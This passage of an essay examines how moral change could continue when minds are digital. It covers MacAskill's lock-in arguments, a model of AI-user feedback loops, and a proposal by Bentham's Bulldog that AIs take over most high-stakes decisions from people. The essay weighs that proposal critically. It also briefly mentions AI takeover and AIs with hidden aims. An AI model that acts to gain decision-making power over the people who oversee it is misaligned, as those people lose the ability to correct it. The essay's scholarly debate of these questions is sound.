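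He calls death "a natural brake" on the persistence of values and power. Digital minds would not age, and their owners could move them to new hardware and copy them exactly, so the same mind might hold the same values for millions of years. He asks readers to imagine that Stalin had uploaded his mind, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, and had staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Sandberg found that dictators usually fall to rivals in their own circle, but a circle of copies would contain no rivals.

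Institutions could last in a similar way. Leaders could train an AGI to enforce a constitution and store copies of the AGI in several places. They could periodically load the original to check that the versions in use still had the same purpose. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant, whereas today the Supreme Court can only interpret their text.

His argument about new minds bears most directly on generational replacement. He expects most future beings to be AIs whose designers choose their preferences. People may also become able to choose the preferences of children. He recalls Planck's claim about science and suggests that moral progress may work in the same way. Perhaps it depends on new beings "trained from scratch", whose makers do not press their own moral views on them too hard. If so, people could entrench the morality of their day once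 they learn to design minds. Well-meaning parents and companies could do this without a dictator. A dictator with this power would hardly need to spy on the population, because its members would sincerely approve of the regime.

MacAskill also thinks people may learn to rewrite their own beliefs and preferences. A religious zealot might choose certainty that no evidence could shake, and a community might press its members to adopt a permanent horror of views it considers racist or communist. Long lives and designed successors would end moral change through generational replacement, and this kind of self-modification would end change within cohorts too.

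None of these techniques needs to be ready from the beginning. A government that could secure itself for only 10 years might use those 10 years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He is not confident that any of it will happen, but he estimates that uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

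The historical claim is the weakest part of the case. MacAskill writes that entrenched values eventually change as new generations replace the old, but half or more of the change on several of the American questions came from within cohorts. Planck's claim also does badly as an account of science. However, MacAskill introduces the moral version with "maybe", and his larger argument requires only that a few people could hold power indefinitely and would not change their minds. His reason for expecting them not to is that a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument.

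A reader's comment on MacAskill's summary raises a different doubt, that several undying powers with conflicting values might compete, and some might create new beings unlike themselves, so that evolution would start again. MacAskill's essay partly answers this with "defence-dominance", a situation in which holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Rivals could then coexist forever without having to change. No one knows whether future technology will favour defenders.

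Digital minds also complicate the claim that a few years are too short for replacement. The limit of 2% a year applies to people, because people take 18 years to grow up. Suppose 30 of a society's 100 adults support a reform, and the society then gives the vote to 100 new digital minds whose makers designed them all to support it. Support rises immediately from 30% to 65%, though nobody has died or changed their mind. The arrival of new members could be the fastest cause of moral change in a compressed reflection, and the direction of that change would depend on whoever made them.

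### AI models as generations

Something like generational replacement already happens among language models on a small scale. AI companies release new models every few months and withdraw old ones. They often train a new model from scratch on an enormous collection of text, then train it further towards the behaviour they want. When a model's moral judgements differ from its predecessor's, the cause may therefore be replacement rather than a change of mind.

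Successive AI models are only loosely comparable to human generations. Mannheim valued newcomers because they meet a culture that others have built, but new models increasingly learn from text that earlier models wrote. Children also learn from their elders' books, so this difference is one of degree. More importantly, a company can test a new model before release and retrain it if it gives unwelcome answers, which parents cannot do with a new generation.

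The values that companies choose need not be narrow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written that it hopes Claude will follow the true universal ethics, if there is one, and otherwise whatever consensus would emerge as humanity's moral traditions develop. The company deliberately avoids prescribing much here, but it still decides how to train Claude towards this goal and whether the result is acceptable.

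A human generation also contains millions of people who disagree with one another, while all the copies of a model share the same training. In a comment on Dai's post, one reader suggests that moral progress comes from many people with different blind spots pointing out each other's errors. The reader also worries that a few very prolific AI systems could dominate that exchange.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines how this might happen when AI models learn from the people they advise. In its mathematical model, a group of users and one AI estimate an unknown number by repeatedly taking imprecise measurements of it. In each round, the AI combines the users' estimates with its own, and the users combine the AI's estimate with theirs. Users treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already includes what they told it. They therefore count their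 own evidence again, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

How much this matters depends on how much of a piece of evidence comes back after each trip through the AI:

returning weight = number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI

Trust of 1 means giving someone else's estimate full weight, and trust of 0.1 means giving it a tenth. With 100 users and trust of 0.1 in both directions, the returning weight is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is the critical value.

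If the returning weight is 0.9, the group counts each measurement 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … times, a total that never exceeds 10. Everybody is overconfident, but the estimates still approach the truth because new measurements keep arriving. If the returning weight is 1.1, the sum is 1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + …, which grows without limit. The earliest measurements, including their errors, then outweigh everything that comes later, and the group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that a group above the critical value will miss the truth. They add that a very large number of users does not automatically push a group above that value, because people and systems tend to give each individual less weight as the group grows.

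They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played members of the public. The copies started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on subjects such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played a trusted expert but only summarised the group's opinions. On one topic, the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the copies started in two camps, and after 200 rounds almost all of them held the same view. A group can therefore reach a consensus by listening to an authority that adds nothing new. But the researchers had told the copies how far to trust the expert, and real people may be more stubborn.

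Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and OpenAI's models. The variety of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after some new versions came out, and stayed lower. After others it rose, possibly because people found more uses for a better model. The falls are consistent with the feedback loop but weak evidence for it, because people may also ask a new model different kinds of questions. A narrower range of topics also need not mean a narrower range of moral opinions.

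The mathematical model applies to moral questions only by analogy, because it assumes a correct answer and a steady supply of independent measurements. The closest moral equivalent of a new measurement may be the judgement of someone whose views the AI has not influenced. Generational replacement would not necessarily supply such people. In the model, a young person who joined the group and gave the AI any weight would soon agree with everyone else, because the AI's estimate would already have accumulated enormous confidence.

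### Substitutes for turnover

Although a population cannot be replaced quickly, the members of a deliberating body can be. Suppose an assembly of 100 people considers a moral question for five years, with each member serving for one year and a quarter of the seats changing every three months. About 500 people would take part, while only a tenth of the population would be replaced in that time. After each changeover, three quarters of the members would remember the previous session, so the assembly would not have to start again.

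Fixed terms would prevent anyone from dominating the assembly for long, and the example of outsiders who moved into biomedical fields suggests that newcomers need not be young to be useful. But new members would come from the same population as the members they replaced. If 30% of adults supported a reform, about 30% of new members would too, so fixed terms would not create the difference in views that lets generational replacement cause moral change.

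New members would be more useful as a check on the veterans. The assembly could give them the best arguments on both sides and compare their conclusions with the veterans'. If 80% of the veterans accepted a conclusion but only 45% of the newcomers did after hearing the same arguments, something other than the arguments, such as loyalty to the group or a persuasive AI adviser, had probably influenced the veterans. The check would fail if newcomers had already spent years consulting the same AI at home.

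Separate groups could also consider the same question independently. In one of the 2018 interviews, MacAskill said that if there is a correct moral view, he would hope that well-informed people with enough time would converge on it. If they did not, he would be more doubtful that there is a fact of the matter. A commenter on Dai's post adds that the order in which people learn things may affect their conclusions, since what they read first shapes how they understand the rest. The groups could therefore hear the arguments in different orders. If ten groups each chose yes or no by tossing a coin, they would all agree only about 0.2% of the time, so unanimity would strongly suggest that something had influenced them in the same direction.

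If all ten groups reached the same answer, the reason could be that it is true, or that they all used the same AI adviser. Giving each group a different adviser would help. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, a group caught in its own feedback loop still becomes certain of a wrong answer. But each group's answer depends on its own early errors, so different groups would settle on different answers, and their disagreement would be a warning that some of them were wrong. Qiu and colleagues are less hopeful about AI personalised to individuals, which they think would only turn one large echo chamber into many small ones.

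Separate groups cannot detect a mistake that all of them share. Ten assemblies of English landowners in 1700 would probably have agreed that a wife should obey her husband, whatever order they heard the arguments in. For such mistakes, MacAskill's suggestion of minds trained from scratch is the nearest substitute for a new generation. Developers could train several models on different selections of text, do little to steer their moral views, and ask them what seems wrong with the present. But an unsteered model may have bad values, which is why companies steer their models. It would be safer to use such models only as critics, with no power to act on their conclusions.

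### Handing decisions to AIs that revise their values

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), which the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote while visiting Forethought, proposes a more radical substitute for generational turnover. It argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, provided that those AIs change their values when they meet better arguments. Turnover would give way to active updating, which Mannheim thought was the only way that people who lived forever could make up for having no new generations.

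Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to become more intelligent and much faster than people, and also more virtuous, because their makers design them with moral aims in mind. Merely taking advice from such AIs would not be enough, because people tend to ignore moral conclusions they dislike. Few people who decide that eating meat is wrong give it up, for example, and people might ignore an AI that told them to take the suffering of wild animals seriously. By Bentham's Bulldog's rough guesses, a future in which people keep running things as they do now would have less than 1% of the value of the best possible one. Those guesses depend on the view that nearly all future value would come from using resources in space as well as possible.

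The proposal sets six conditions for handing over most decisions.

| Condition | What people would need to see first |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, either from how they act when they could misbehave or from study of their inner workings |
| Philosophical aptitude | Signs that they are better at philosophy than the best humans, from surveys of philosophers and specially designed tests |
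| No lock-in | Willingness to change their values in response to new evidence |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | Great superiority over people in the decisions at stake |
| Testing | A good record in less important matters, such as running a company, and then a period of deciding jointly with people |

Power could pass to digital minds gradually. If they gained political rights and became very numerous, they would come to make most decisions by ordinary democratic means. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to how people already hand power to future generations. Parents know their descendants will disagree with them, yet most would oppose locking in today's values forever.

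A population of AIs would differ from future generations of people in some important ways. Generational replacement changes about 2% of the adult population each year, and the old and the young live side by side for decades. Nobody has much success designing the young to hold particular views, and their own children can reverse their mistakes. By contrast, a handful of companies would set the AIs' starting values, and the AIs might have no successors except the ones they chose to make.

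Bentham's Bulldog answers several other objections. One is that people would lose their say. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand decisions to elected representatives, and that people could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. Governments could prevent one company from seizing power through its own AI by requiring models from several companies to agree on a plan. Lock-in is also a risk if people keep power, since they have sometimes kept harmful institutions for centuries. To those who would prefer that people stay in charge and take advice from AI, Bentham's Bulldog replies that letting an amateur veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would not improve his play.

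No result as clear as a win in chess would show that an AI had been right about the moral importance of wild animals. The proposed survey of philosophers could establish that AIs argue well, but the conclusions that Bentham's Bulldog most wants from them are the ones that people would resist. The philosophers might mark the AIs down for correct conclusions, or accept wrong ones because the AIs were persuasive. One of the human failings that Dai lists, a weakness for philosophical arguments that merely sound plausible, makes this problem worse. The worse people are at moral philosophy, the more they could gain from handing it over to AIs, but the less able they are to judge which AIs to trust with it.

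Two of the conditions are also in tension. The AIs should change their values, but only for good reasons, and their training will determine which reasons they find good. A model might revise its opinions every day in response to argument without ever leaving the range its makers allowed. Its values would then be locked in, even though it would seem open-minded to everyone who talked to it.

In 2018 MacAskill rejected a simpler version of the idea, saying that telling AIs to find out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". He wanted AIs to supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people made the judgements themselves or passed them to AIs gradually over a very long time. Bentham's Bulldog also wants a period of joint decisions, and says that the piece is mainly about whether to hand over, not when. The disagreement is therefore partly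 about timing. With thousands of years, people could test AIs on one decision after another and wait for the results, but in a compressed reflection they would have to judge the AIs before most of the results were in.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests making an early handover reversible, so that people could take power back through a legal process like a constitutional convention. The same could apply to any conclusion of a short reflection, whether people or AIs had reached it. If a decision lapsed after 25 years unless voters renewed it, about half of those voters would have become adults since it was made. After 50 years, almost all of them would have. Generational replacement would then happen after the reflection instead of during it. But this would work only if whoever held power after 25 years still allowed the vote, and a government that had used its first 10 years to secure its power for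 the next 20 might not.
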